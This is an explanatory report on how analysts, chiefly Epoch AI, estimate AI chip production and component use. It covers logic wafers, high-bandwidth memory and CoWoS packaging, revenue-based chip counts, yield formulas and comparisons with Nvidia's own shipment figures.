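# Measuring AI compute supply chains from component data: methods, limits and comparison with chip-sales estimates

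## The parts of an AI chip and what companies disclose about them

AI chips are processors that train and run AI models. Making one takes advanced logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and very few firms can supply any of these. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of the advanced logic wafers, which are 300 mm silicon discs cut into the dies that do the computing. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. TSMC also runs the main advanced packaging process, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which joins logic and memory into one unit.

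A shortage of any one input limits how many AI chips the world can make, so it matters how much of each input goes to each chip designer (the company whose chip it is, such as Nvidia or Google). Analysts have to estimate these amounts from financial statements, product specifications, teardowns and industry reports, because neither the designers nor TSMC publish them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) announced a dataset of such estimates in May 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, publishes its method along with its numbers.

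### One chip, from wafer to data centre

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300, also known as Blackwell Ultra, made up 63% of Nvidia's AI chip unit sales in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC makes the logic wafers for the B300 on its 4NP process, part of its 5-nanometre family. Each B300 needs two logic dies, both about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Nvidia says the link between the dies carries 10 terabytes a second, fast enough for software to treat the pair as a single processor. The finished package counts as one chip, however many dies it holds.

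A B300 carries 288 GB of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, in eight stacks of twelve memory dies each. A correction note under Nvidia's technical post gives twelve stacks, but the same post lists an 8,192-bit memory interface, which implies eight because each HBM3E stack is 1,024 bits wide. The error does not affect estimates in gigabytes, but an analyst who counted twelve stacks would overstate the B300's memory needs by half. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* names SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers and says that Nvidia may buy memory directly, while its manufacturing partners procure most other raw materials. Nvidia can therefore own HBM that is not yet in a chip.

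At the packaging stage, TSMC joins logic and memory by placing the two dies and the eight stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring dense enough to connect them. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* explains that the interposer sits on a substrate because wiring measured in nanometres does not connect directly to the much coarser wiring of a circuit board. Outsiders can check some of this by taking a package apart. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) reports a teardown of the B300's predecessor, which found two dies of near-maximum size, eight SK Hynix stacks and a variant of CoWoS that links the dies through small silicon bridges. A teardown is good evidence of what one package holds, but it cannot show how many packages exist or how often Nvidia uses a different memory supplier.

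Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives one to four weeks for testing and dicing a wafer of logic dies, then about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and final testing. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package Nvidia's final products. Many B300s go into Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 B300s and 36 of Nvidia's Grace CPUs.

Nvidia then sells the product, often to a server maker, system integrator or distributor rather than to the company that will use it. Many of these direct customers resell to cloud companies. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, attributes 76% of Data Center revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. After this second sale, the rack still has to be installed in a data centre and switched on.

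### Why one chip can belong to several quarters

Several easily confused terms describe different points along this chain. Capacity is the most a plant could make in a period, and output is what it actually made. Consumption is the amount of a component used in a designer's chips, whether or not anyone has bought them. Inventory is what a company holds but has not yet sold. Company accounts divide it into raw materials, work in process (unfinished chips) and finished goods. Shipment is the physical dispatch of a product, and sale is when the designer records revenue. Epoch AI treats the two as simultaneous. Deployment comes last, when the chip is running in a data centre.

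Suppose Nvidia sells a B300 on 3 March 2026. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the sale, around 23 December 2025, and that the chip enters packaging about eight weeks before the sale, around 6 January 2026. The chip's logic therefore counts toward the last quarter of 2025, while its packaging and memory count toward the first quarter of 2026, as does the sale. Nvidia may have bought the memory in autumn 2025. If the customer takes two months to install the rack, deployment falls in the second quarter of 2026.

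Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters. A chip sold on 20 January falls in Nvidia's fourth fiscal quarter but the first calendar quarter.

Some chips remain unsold long after they are made. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s, an older model, at the end of 2025, probably intended for Chinese customers once exports were allowed. The US government licensed small shipments in February 2026, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them when it published its annual report. An estimate of component consumption has to include these unsold chips, which a record of sales would miss, because their wafers, memory and packaging had already been used.

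Epoch AI reports each designer's consumption as a share of world supply, but it measures supply differently for each component. For logic, it counts completed wafers, which it infers from TSMC's revenue. For CoWoS, it uses the capacity of the packaging lines, whether or not TSMC filled them, and for HBM it uses the market's value in dollars. A designer with a 50% share of CoWoS has therefore used half of what the lines could have packaged, while a 50% share of HBM is half of the market's dollar value.

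### What the companies publish

Nvidia matters most here, but the detail in its accounts is of limited use for counting chips. It reports two segments, Graphics and the larger Compute & Networking, and gives a figure for Data Center revenue within the latter. Nvidia reported Data Center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of it came from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. S&P Global (2026) gives the same kind of split for the previous quarter, at $48.7 billion and $40.3 billion. This breakdown shows who is buying, but it is little use for working out how many B300s Nvidia made, because hyperscalers may have spent the money on B300s, newer chips or network switches.

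Nvidia's management occasionally gives more detail. On the November 2025 earnings call (Rev, *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*), the company credited most of its growth in compute revenue to the GB300, the rack-scale form of the B300. VectorShift's summary of the call lists about $2 billion of revenue from the older Hopper generation and about $50 million from the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. These unusually specific figures let an analyst subtract Hopper revenue from that quarter's Data Center total of $51 billion. The analyst must still divide the Blackwell revenue among several models and guess a price for each.

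Nvidia's balance sheet also doesn't break down inventory by chip, only by stage of production. In January 2026, the company reported $21.4 billion of inventory, made up of $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of work in process and $8.8 billion of finished goods. Its supply commitments rose to $390 billion in the autumn of 2026, from $279 billion a quarter earlier, but commitments to buy components don't show how many it has used.

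Other companies leave out different information. The table compares Nvidia's disclosures with those that Epoch AI uses for the rest of the supply chain. In the table, Instinct is AMD's line of AI chips, and Broadcom is Google's partner in making TPUs.

| Company | What it publishes | What outsiders must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Share of wafer revenue by process node, e.g. 28% from 3 nm in Q4 2025 | Wafer counts and prices; CoWoS capacity |
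| SK Hynix | DRAM revenue each quarter; in some quarters HBM's share of it, e.g. about 30% in Q3 2024 and 40% in Q4 2024 | HBM revenue in the other quarters |
| Micron | HBM revenue at irregular intervals, e.g. over $1 billion in fiscal Q2 2025 | HBM revenue in the other quarters |
| Nvidia | Revenue by segment; Data Center revenue by type of customer; inventory by stage | Units of each chip, and usually revenue too |
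| AMD | Company-wide revenue and inventory by stage | Instinct units, and Instinct's share of inventory |
| Broadcom | AI chip revenue, and roughly how much of it is networking | TPU revenue and units |
| Amazon | Capital spending plans, e.g. $200 billion for 2026 | Units of Trainium, its AI chip |

TSMC publishes the most regular figures, and they cover all its customers. The same production lines also make chips for phones and PCs, so revenue by node can narrow estimates of total wafers but not show which customers bought them. The evidence is weakest for Google and Amazon. Their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips, so this inventory never appears on either company's balance sheet. Epoch AI does not model it and acknowledges that it probably underestimates the components the two companies use, especially HBM.

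### Two directions of estimation

Given this incomplete evidence, an analyst can estimate the number of chips from either end of the supply chain. One method starts with the supply of a component. The analyst estimates how much of it exists, judges how much a designer could have obtained, and divides that by the amount used in each chip.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese buyers in December 2024, just before US controls took effect. Epoch AI cites this estimate to help explain a gap in its own memory totals, but it also gives an upper limit on chip production. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so 7 million would be enough for 1.75 million chips. The actual number could be much lower, because Huawei would also have needed logic dies and packaging, and the buyers may have stored the memory or used it in other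 chips.

The other method works backward from a count of chips to a quantity of components. The analyst multiplies the count by the contents of each chip and allows for losses in manufacturing. Epoch AI uses this method for its component dataset. It starts with quarterly chip volumes from AI Chip Sales, its separate dataset of finished chips, which is based partly on designers' revenue. It shifts those volumes back to the quarters when the chips were made and adds chips that designers had made but not sold. It then converts the totals into quantities of wafers, packaging and memory, and compares these with estimated world supply.

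Epoch AI calculates component consumption from chip counts and does not observe it upstream. For example, it has not seen how many wafers TSMC set aside for Nvidia. If AI Chip Sales overstated B300 shipments by 10%, the component dataset would also overstate the wafers, packaging and memory in those shipments by 10%. The two datasets would still agree, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

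The supply totals, by contrast, rest on manufacturers' revenue and industry estimates of capacity. If the chip counts had implied far more HBM than the memory makers sold, at least one of the two would have to be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists cross-checking its chip-sales estimates as one use of the dataset, through comparisons with outside estimates like these. Such a comparison tests the chip-sales estimates only if the outside analyst did not start from the same revenue figures and chip prices.

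### What the dataset covers

The component dataset covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by quarter and chip type for 2024 and 2025. It assigns the components in TPUs to Google and those in Trainium chips to Amazon, although outside partners help design or make both. An analyst who works from manufacturing contracts might list TPUs under Broadcom instead, which would make the two sets of figures hard to compare directly.

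Epoch AI tracks four chip designers. Its *FAQ* lists Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Groq, SambaNova, Huawei and Cambricon as companies it does not track, and their components fall into a residual row for everything unassigned. OpenAI has since added to the list of untracked designers by unveiling an inference chip in June 2026 that Broadcom designed and TSMC builds (Hsiao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts Broadcom-designed, TSMC-built inference chip as model makers diversify silicon*). The chip also complicates the estimate for Google, which assumes that TPUs bring in 85% of Broadcom's revenue from custom AI chips in one quarter of 2026, because that share becomes harder to guess as Broadcom gains customers.

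The dataset also excludes everything outside the chip package. It counts the B300 but not the Grace CPU beside it, the rack, the networking, the cooling, the power supply or the building. Its cost figures therefore cover only making the chips and are far lower than the cost of an AI data centre.

Epoch AI's *Downloads* page dates the current data file to 23 July 2026, and on 26 November the documentation still listed the same four designers and eight quarters. There are therefore no component estimates for 2026, a year in which Nvidia's quarterly Data Center revenue rose to more than double its level a year earlier. Nvidia has also begun to ship Blackwell's successor, Rubin, which uses TSMC's 3 nm process instead of its 5 nm family, so estimates of who used which logic wafers in 2025 may already be a poor guide to current use.

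## How finished AI chips are counted

The component estimates use chip counts from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they are running yet. Epoch AI infers most of these counts from revenue.

### Revenue divided by price

For Nvidia and AMD, the calculation for each chip model is:

units = revenue from AI hardware × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average revenue per chip

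Nvidia's quarter ending 26 October 2025 is a good example because Nvidia gave figures for Hopper and H20 on its earnings call. Total revenue was $57.0 billion. Subtracting gaming, professional graphics and cars, which Nvidia reports separately, leaves Data Center revenue of $51.2 billion. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* divides this into $43.0 billion for compute and $8.2 billion for networking. Epoch AI excludes networking because it consists of cables, switches and other equipment that connects chips. Compute revenue still includes some software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99% of it. At 97%, hardware revenue is $41.7 billion.

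The analyst then divides this sum among chip models. Subtracting the $2 billion for Hopper leaves $39.7 billion for Blackwell. H20 revenue was too small to affect the result; Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the earnings call that large Chinese orders "never materialized", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The B300 accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, or $26.5 billion, and the B200 for the remaining $13.2 billion.

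Price is harder to estimate. Epoch AI puts the B200 at $33,000 to $42,000 (central value about $37,000) and the B300 at $38,000 to $49,000 (central value about $43,000). It based the B200 range mainly on the price of the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200s. Analysts' estimates for that rack work out to $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but this includes networking. For the B300, Epoch AI added 10 to 20%, mostly because of its extra memory.

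Dividing revenue by the central prices gives about 616,000 B300s and 358,000 B200s. Hopper chips at $25,000 each add 80,000, for a total of 1.05 million.

Epoch AI's own figures give a total within 1% of the hand calculation. The January 2026 version of its table lists 180,066 B300s, 96,588 B200s and 23,295 Hopper chips for 1 to 26 October 2025. Epoch AI spreads sales evenly across each of Nvidia's fiscal quarters, so scaling those 26 days up to 91 recovers its full-quarter estimates of about 630,000 B300s, 338,000 B200s and 82,000 Hopper chips.

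The next table shows how the Blackwell count changes with each assumption.

| Assumption | B300s | B200s | All Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 616,000 | 358,000 | 974,000 |
| B300 brings in half of Blackwell revenue | 462,000 | 537,000 | 999,000 |
| Both prices at the low end | 697,000 | 401,000 | 1,099,000 |
| Both prices at the high end | 541,000 | 315,000 | 856,000 |
| 10% of Blackwell revenue is for server parts outside the chip price | 554,000 | 322,000 | 877,000 |

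An error in product mix barely changes the total here, because the two chips have similar prices, but it lowers the B300 count by a quarter. This matters little for estimating Nvidia's total chip sales, but more for estimating memory, since a B300 carries about 100 GB more than a B200. An error in price moves every count in the opposite direction, and uncertainty in price alone gives a range of about 12% either side of the central case.

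Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers, which makes it harder to estimate chip counts from revenue. One breakdown of an eight-chip H100 server put its price 38% above that of the chips alone. Dividing all compute revenue by the price of a bare chip therefore overcounts chips, because some of that revenue paid for other server parts. Subtracting the revenue from those parts and then dividing by a rack price undercounts chips, because the rack price already includes the parts. Epoch AI thinks the average server premium is well below 30%, since other companies assemble most Nvidia servers and some of the parts count as networking. Rather than model the premium separately, it widens its price ranges to allow for it.

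Epoch AI combines these uncertainties in a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing every uncertain input at random many times to measure how widely the result varies. Its 90% interval for the B300s sold in those 26 days of October is 153,000 to 212,000, or about 15% below to 18% above the central estimate. Most intervals in the dataset are wider, with an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

### Different evidence for each designer

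Nvidia is the easiest case because it reported compute revenue directly. AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips and its EPYC server CPUs together, as part of data centre revenue. It has said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that revenue from its MI300 chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI estimates Instinct revenue in the other quarters to be consistent with these two figures, with Instinct's share of data centre revenue rising from about 30% at the start of 2024 to about 47% at the end.

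Epoch AI had less information for 2025. In the second quarter, export controls hit AMD's chip for the Chinese market and demand for the MI325X was weak, so Epoch AI put Instinct's share at 25 to 40%, or $0.8 to $1.3 billion. At the same price per chip, the top of that range implies about 60% more chips than the bottom. Discounts add uncertainty about the price. Epoch AI's range for the MI300X is $10,000 to $15,000, and Microsoft reportedly pays about $10,000.

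Estimates of Google's TPU numbers start from what Google spends on the chips, because it kept them for its own data centres through 2025. Google buys them from Broadcom, which reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Broadcom's management said custom accelerators made up roughly 65% of this, or $13 billion, and networking made up the rest. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that $13 billion to Google. As a check, it notes that Google's capital spending rose by about 75% in 2025, and that TPU spending would have reached $12 to $13 billion if it had grown at the same rate.

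Neither company publishes a price per TPU, so Epoch AI builds one from a bill of materials, a list of the chip's components and their costs. It adds up the logic die, memory, packaging and supporting hardware, then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI assumes a margin of 50 to 65%. A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would therefore sell for $10,000 to about $14,300, and a billion dollars would buy between 70,000 and 100,000 chips. The evidence for the margin is largely a 55% estimate from the bank UBS and remarks by Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, who rejected an analyst's suggestion of 45 to 50% in early 2026. Outside estimates of the v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000, against Epoch AI's median of $12,000. Because the TPU count relies on a cost model, it already contains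 assumptions about the components that analysts later use it to estimate.

In February 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI adopted this as the total through the end of 2025, replacing its earlier estimate of 2.5 million. The year-end total is uncertain because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and because Amazon made the announcement five weeks after the year ended. Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10%. The split by period is much less certain, because Amazon gave only a cumulative figure. Epoch AI assigns about 300,000 chips to 2024, 450,000 to the first half of 2025 and 650,000 to the second, based partly on the shape of a chart by SemiAnalysis.

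### Testing the count against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Small print on his slide indicated that Nvidia counted the two dies in each Blackwell package as separate GPUs, so the 6 million GPUs amounted to 3 million packages.

A reader who missed the small print would conclude that Nvidia had shipped 50% more Blackwells than Hoppers, when it had shipped 25% fewer packages. They would also think that Epoch AI had missed more than half of all Blackwells. In a component estimate, an analyst who took 6 million as the number of packages would look for 12 million dies and twice the actual amount of memory. Nvidia's small print applies the same convention to Rubin, so readers could make the same mistake with newer chips.

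With both sides in packages, the comparison is as follows.

| Generation | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% higher |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% lower |
| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | 2% lower |

The combined totals agree closely partly by luck, because the two errors offset each other. The Hopper result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's changelog records that in January 2026 its researchers fixed a bug that had made Nvidia's prices too high. The fix apparently pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosure, so they raised their price assumptions and ended up with almost the same count as before. Using the disclosure to adjust prices is reasonable, but it means the disclosure is no longer an independent test of the count.

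Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that would mean 5 million chips, too many to round to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would mean 4.2 million. Huang may have rounded the $100 billion heavily, or Epoch AI may have credited Hopper with revenue from servers, software or other chips.

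Blackwell is the better test. Epoch AI's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, well short of 6 million. That gap is too large for rounding to explain, and the head of a listed company is more likely to round sales down than up. At Epoch AI's central prices, those packages would have cost about $100 billion. Dividing that by 3 million packages gives an average of about $33,000, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for the B200 and below its range for the B300. Its prices are therefore probably too high, unless it assigned too little revenue to Blackwell. Epoch AI lists both possibilities and adds that cheaper versions of the chips may have sold in larger numbers than it assumed.

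Market-research totals allow a looser comparison. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) valued the market for AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The costs in Epoch AI's January 2026 table add up to about $51 billion for the same quarter. TechInsights' total would be expected to be higher because it includes AI CPUs, which Epoch AI leaves out. Even matching dollar totals would be weak evidence that the unit counts match, because two analysts can assume different chip prices.

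### Units and computing power

Counting chips alone would give a small TPU the same weight as a B300, so Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), based on the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the reference value for an H100 as 1,979 trillion operations per second. A TPU v7 is rated at about 2.3 times that, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's sales table implies ratios of about 2.5 for a B200 or B300, 0.9 for a TPU v6e, 0.2 for the older TPU v5e and 0.15 for an H20.

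Because of these differences, a revision can change estimated computing power much more than the estimated number of chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about which TPUs Google had bought and when, on experts' advice. It now assumed that production switches quickly from one generation to the next, and it lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margins. The estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5% and their total cost by about 3%, but their computing power rose by 36%.

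Suppose, for example, that an analyst has assigned $270 million of Google's spending to the v5e. At about $2,700 each, that is 100,000 chips, or 20,000 H100e. If the money went to the v6e instead, at about $4,060 each, it would buy 67,000 chips, a third fewer, but provide 62,000 H100e, about three times as much computing power. In the actual revision, other changes outweighed the fall in unit count. These included the lower margins, which made each TPU cheaper, so a given sum bought more of them.

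H100e is calculated from chips' specifications on paper. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training models, where the speed of calculation is usually the limit, and less accurate for uses that depend on memory. The choice of measure can also change the apparent growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes memory and communication between chips, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

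H100e is the wrong unit for component estimates. The B200 and B300 have the same H100e rating but different amounts of memory. Epoch AI's sales table also combines the H100, which has 80 GB, with the H200, which has 141 GB. An analyst estimating how much memory Nvidia used therefore needs separate unit counts for each model.

### Counts for 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which launched the dataset in January 2026, put total sales to date at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's methodology now gives about 20 million, more than 10 million of them sold in 2025. For the last quarter of 2025, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists 2.96 million H100e from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD and 221,000 from Amazon. Nvidia accounted for about 65% of the listed companies' total. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each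 quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

The most detailed count for the second half of 2026 is of TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e. The average computing power per TPU therefore rose from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5. That is slightly more than a v7 provides, which suggests that the shipments already included the newest generation. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of one chip of that generation, the TPU 8i, during its third fiscal quarter.

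The companies mostly disclosed dollar figures in this period. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its next quarter, more than it earned from AI chips in all of fiscal 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform brought in $20 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales in the previous quarter, so analysts have little history for estimating a price. The $20 billion would mean 400,000 Rubins if Nvidia earned $50,000 per package, or about 286,000 at $70,000. Both counts would be too high if part of the money paid for Vera CPUs or networking.

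Google has begun to sell TPUs as well as use them. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that deliveries to customers' data centres began in the second quarter of 2026, but that Google will record most of the revenue in 2027. Applying the method used for Nvidia to Google's sales would therefore put many of these chips in the wrong year, and adding Google's sales to Broadcom's would count the same chips twice. These errors could be large, since SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, of which it will buy about 400,000 and rent 600,000 through Google's cloud.

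## Converting chips into components, and components into chips

To turn a count of finished chips into an estimate of components, an analyst needs to know what each chip contains and how much material the factories lose in making it. Epoch AI uses three formulas:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

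HBM dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

The "chips' worth of dies" is the number of dies on a wafer divided by the number in each chip. Die yield is the fraction of dies that pass their tests, and packaging yield is the fraction of packages that work after TSMC joins the parts. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because TSMC cannot recover the logic dies and memory stacks from a failed package, even though they worked before packaging.

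Because the HBM estimate is in dollars, a wrong price distorts it even when the number of gigabytes is right.

### How many fit on a wafer

Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm logic wafer is unusable, which leaves a circle 294 mm wide with an area of about 67,900 square millimetres. Dividing that by 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of one Blackwell die, gives 85 dies. The true number is lower because rectangular dies cannot fill a circle. A standard approximation subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim:

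dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the usable diameter and A is the area of one die. For an 800 mm² die, the result is about 62 dies per wafer. A B300 needs two dies, so one wafer holds enough dies for about 31 chips.

Many of those dies will not work. Epoch AI gives a typical yield of 50 to 85% for advanced processes, with larger dies at the lower end. If flaws land on the wafer at random, a larger die is more likely to contain one. An 800 mm² die works only if both of its halves are free of flaws, so if 60% of such dies work, about 77% of dies half that size would work (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6).

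The number of packages per CoWoS wafer depends on the size of the interposer, which sits under the logic dies and memory. Epoch AI estimates this size by laying out the dies and memory stacks, with each stack taking 11 by 11 mm, and then calculates how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer. The B300's two 800 mm² dies and eight memory stacks cover about 2,570 mm², not counting the space between them. TSMC gives a limit of about 2,700 mm² for CoWoS-S, the version with a single silicon interposer, and recommends other versions for larger interposers. Blackwell chips use one of these, CoWoS-L.

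Few interposers fit on a wafer, so a small change in their size can greatly change how many fit. A straight grid fits 16 interposers of 54 by 55 mm on a wafer, but only 14 if each is a millimetre longer and wider. An increase of less than 4% in each interposer's area therefore cuts the wafer's output by an eighth.

The chip's specifications don't determine the number either. *AI Supply Chain* (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a Morgan Stanley research note, gives 14 chips per CoWoS wafer for the B300 and 8 for its successor, Rubin, although it lists both chips with two 850 mm² compute dies and eight memory stacks. An analyst who used the B300's figure for Rubin would overestimate the number of Rubins by 75%.

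### One million B300s

The example below uses round numbers. The yields and the memory price come from the ranges in Epoch AI's study of the B200's production cost, because the B200 uses the same logic process and generation of memory.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per logic wafer | 62, or 31 chips' worth | Two 800 mm² dies per chip |
| Die yield | 60% | Central value for the B200; range 40–70% |
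| Packages per CoWoS wafer | 16 | Interposer of 54 by 55 mm |
| Packaging yield | 90% | Upper part of the B200 range, 65–95% |
| Memory | 288 GB | B300 specification |
| Memory price | $15 per GB | Central value for the B200; range $14–17 |

The packaging yield is near the top of its range because CoWoS-L has improved. According to Epoch AI, yields started low, recovered after a change to the chip's masks in late 2024 and rose further in 2025. Epoch AI still assumes that CoWoS-L yields are below the 95 to 99% of the older CoWoS-S.

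At a packaging yield of 90%, TSMC has to start 1.11 million packages to finish a million. Those packages need 2.22 million working dies. At a die yield of 60%, TSMC has to make 3.70 million dies, which takes about 59,700 logic wafers. At 16 packages per wafer, packaging takes about 69,400 CoWoS wafers. The packages also need 320 million gigabytes of memory, which costs $4.8 billion. The 111,000 packages that fail contain 222,000 working dies and $480 million of memory.

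Other plausible yields give quite different estimates. The same million chips would need 71,700 logic wafers at a die yield of 50% and 42,200 at 85%, the two ends of Epoch AI's general range. At a packaging yield of 65%, they would need 82,700 logic wafers, 96,200 CoWoS wafers and $6.6 billion of memory.

Chan and colleagues' figures imply 71,400 CoWoS wafers per million B300s, only 3% more than in the example. They multiply wafers by 14 to get shipments, with no separate yield, so the 14 presumably counts only packages that work. That would roughly match the example, where 16 packages per wafer at 90% yield leave 14.4. For memory, they multiply shipments by 288 GB without adjusting for yield. Their total is therefore the memory inside finished chips, which is 10% less than Nvidia would have to buy in the example.

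The logic figures differ much more. The note implies 79,300 logic wafers per million B300s, a third more than the example. The note's larger die explains a small part of the difference, since only about 57 dies of 850 mm² fit on a wafer. Die yield would have to be about 49%, just below Epoch AI's general range, to explain the rest at the same packaging yield. Neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes the yield, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is more accurate.

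### From components back to chips

Rearranging the formulas gives the number of chips that a given stock of components could make. Each component sets its own ceiling:

logic ceiling = logic wafers × chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

packaging ceiling = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

memory ceiling = gigabytes of HBM × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

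The number of chips cannot exceed the lowest of these. Suppose Nvidia has 80,000 logic wafers, 70,000 CoWoS wafers and 300 million gigabytes of HBM for B300s. With the inputs above, the logic would be enough for 1.34 million chips, the packaging for 1.01 million and the memory for about 940,000. Nvidia could therefore make at most about 940,000 B300s, and more CoWoS wafers would not raise that limit. Another 30 million gigabytes of memory would raise it to 1.01 million, where packaging becomes the constraint.

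An analyst who knows the supply of only one component can calculate the maximum number of chips it allows, but the real number may be far lower. The components also have to be available to the same company at the right time.

The next table shows the effect of an error of 10% of its value in one input to the B300 example. For instance, a packaging yield assumed to be 90% might really be 81% or 99%. The middle columns give the wafers and memory needed for a million chips. The last column gives the number of chips that the original quantities of wafers and memory could make.

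| True value of the input | Logic wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM | Chips possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 59,700 | 69,400 | $4.8bn | 1,000,000 |
| Packages per wafer 10% lower | 59,700 | 77,200 | $4.8bn | 900,000 |
| Packages per wafer 10% higher | 59,700 | 63,100 | $4.8bn | 1,000,000 |
| Packaging yield 10% lower | 66,400 | 77,200 | $5.3bn | 900,000 |
| Packaging yield 10% higher | 54,300 | 63,100 | $4.4bn | 1,100,000 |
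| Die yield 10% lower | 66,400 | 69,400 | $4.8bn | 900,000 |
| Die yield 10% higher | 54,300 | 69,400 | $4.8bn | 1,000,000 |

When converting chips into components, a 10% lower input raises the quantity needed by 11%, and a 10% higher input cuts it by 9%. The effects are less symmetrical when converting components into chips. A shortfall in any input lowers the number of chips, because the original component quantities were just enough for a million. Better die yield or more packages per wafer doesn't raise the number by itself, because the other two components still allow only a million chips. Only a higher packaging yield can do so alone, because it raises the number of chips that all three components allow.

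Epoch AI runs these uncertain inputs through a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 draws. In an earlier version of the analysis, Epoch AI drew every parameter independently. That probably makes the range for logic wafers too narrow, because some errors are correlated. If a die is larger than Epoch AI estimates, fewer dies fit on the wafer and a smaller fraction of them work.

### Who starts from the components

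SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, the most detailed commercial model of this kind, estimates chip volumes from both supply and demand. The supply side combines foundry wafer orders, packaging bookings and memory makers' production plans to estimate how many chips could be made. The demand side tracks shipments of each chip separately. SemiAnalysis then reconciles the two estimates and treats the gap between them as an early sign of a shortage. The model covers 22 vendors and more than 85 products, with forecasts to 2030.

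The list of inputs is public and includes wafers by process, dies per wafer, package sizes and yields at five packaging companies, but SemiAnalysis sells the models containing the values only to institutional customers. Its companion model of the foundries draws on company filings, customs data, its own research and estimates of how many wafers each machine can process. Other analysts could obtain the filings and customs data, but not the research or the machine estimates.

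*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), gives an example of converting wafers into chips. It estimates that if smartphone makers gave up a quarter of their 437,000 wafers on TSMC's 3 nm process in 2026, those wafers would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. These are upper limits based only on the supply of logic wafers, since the article notes that the chips would also need memory and packaging.

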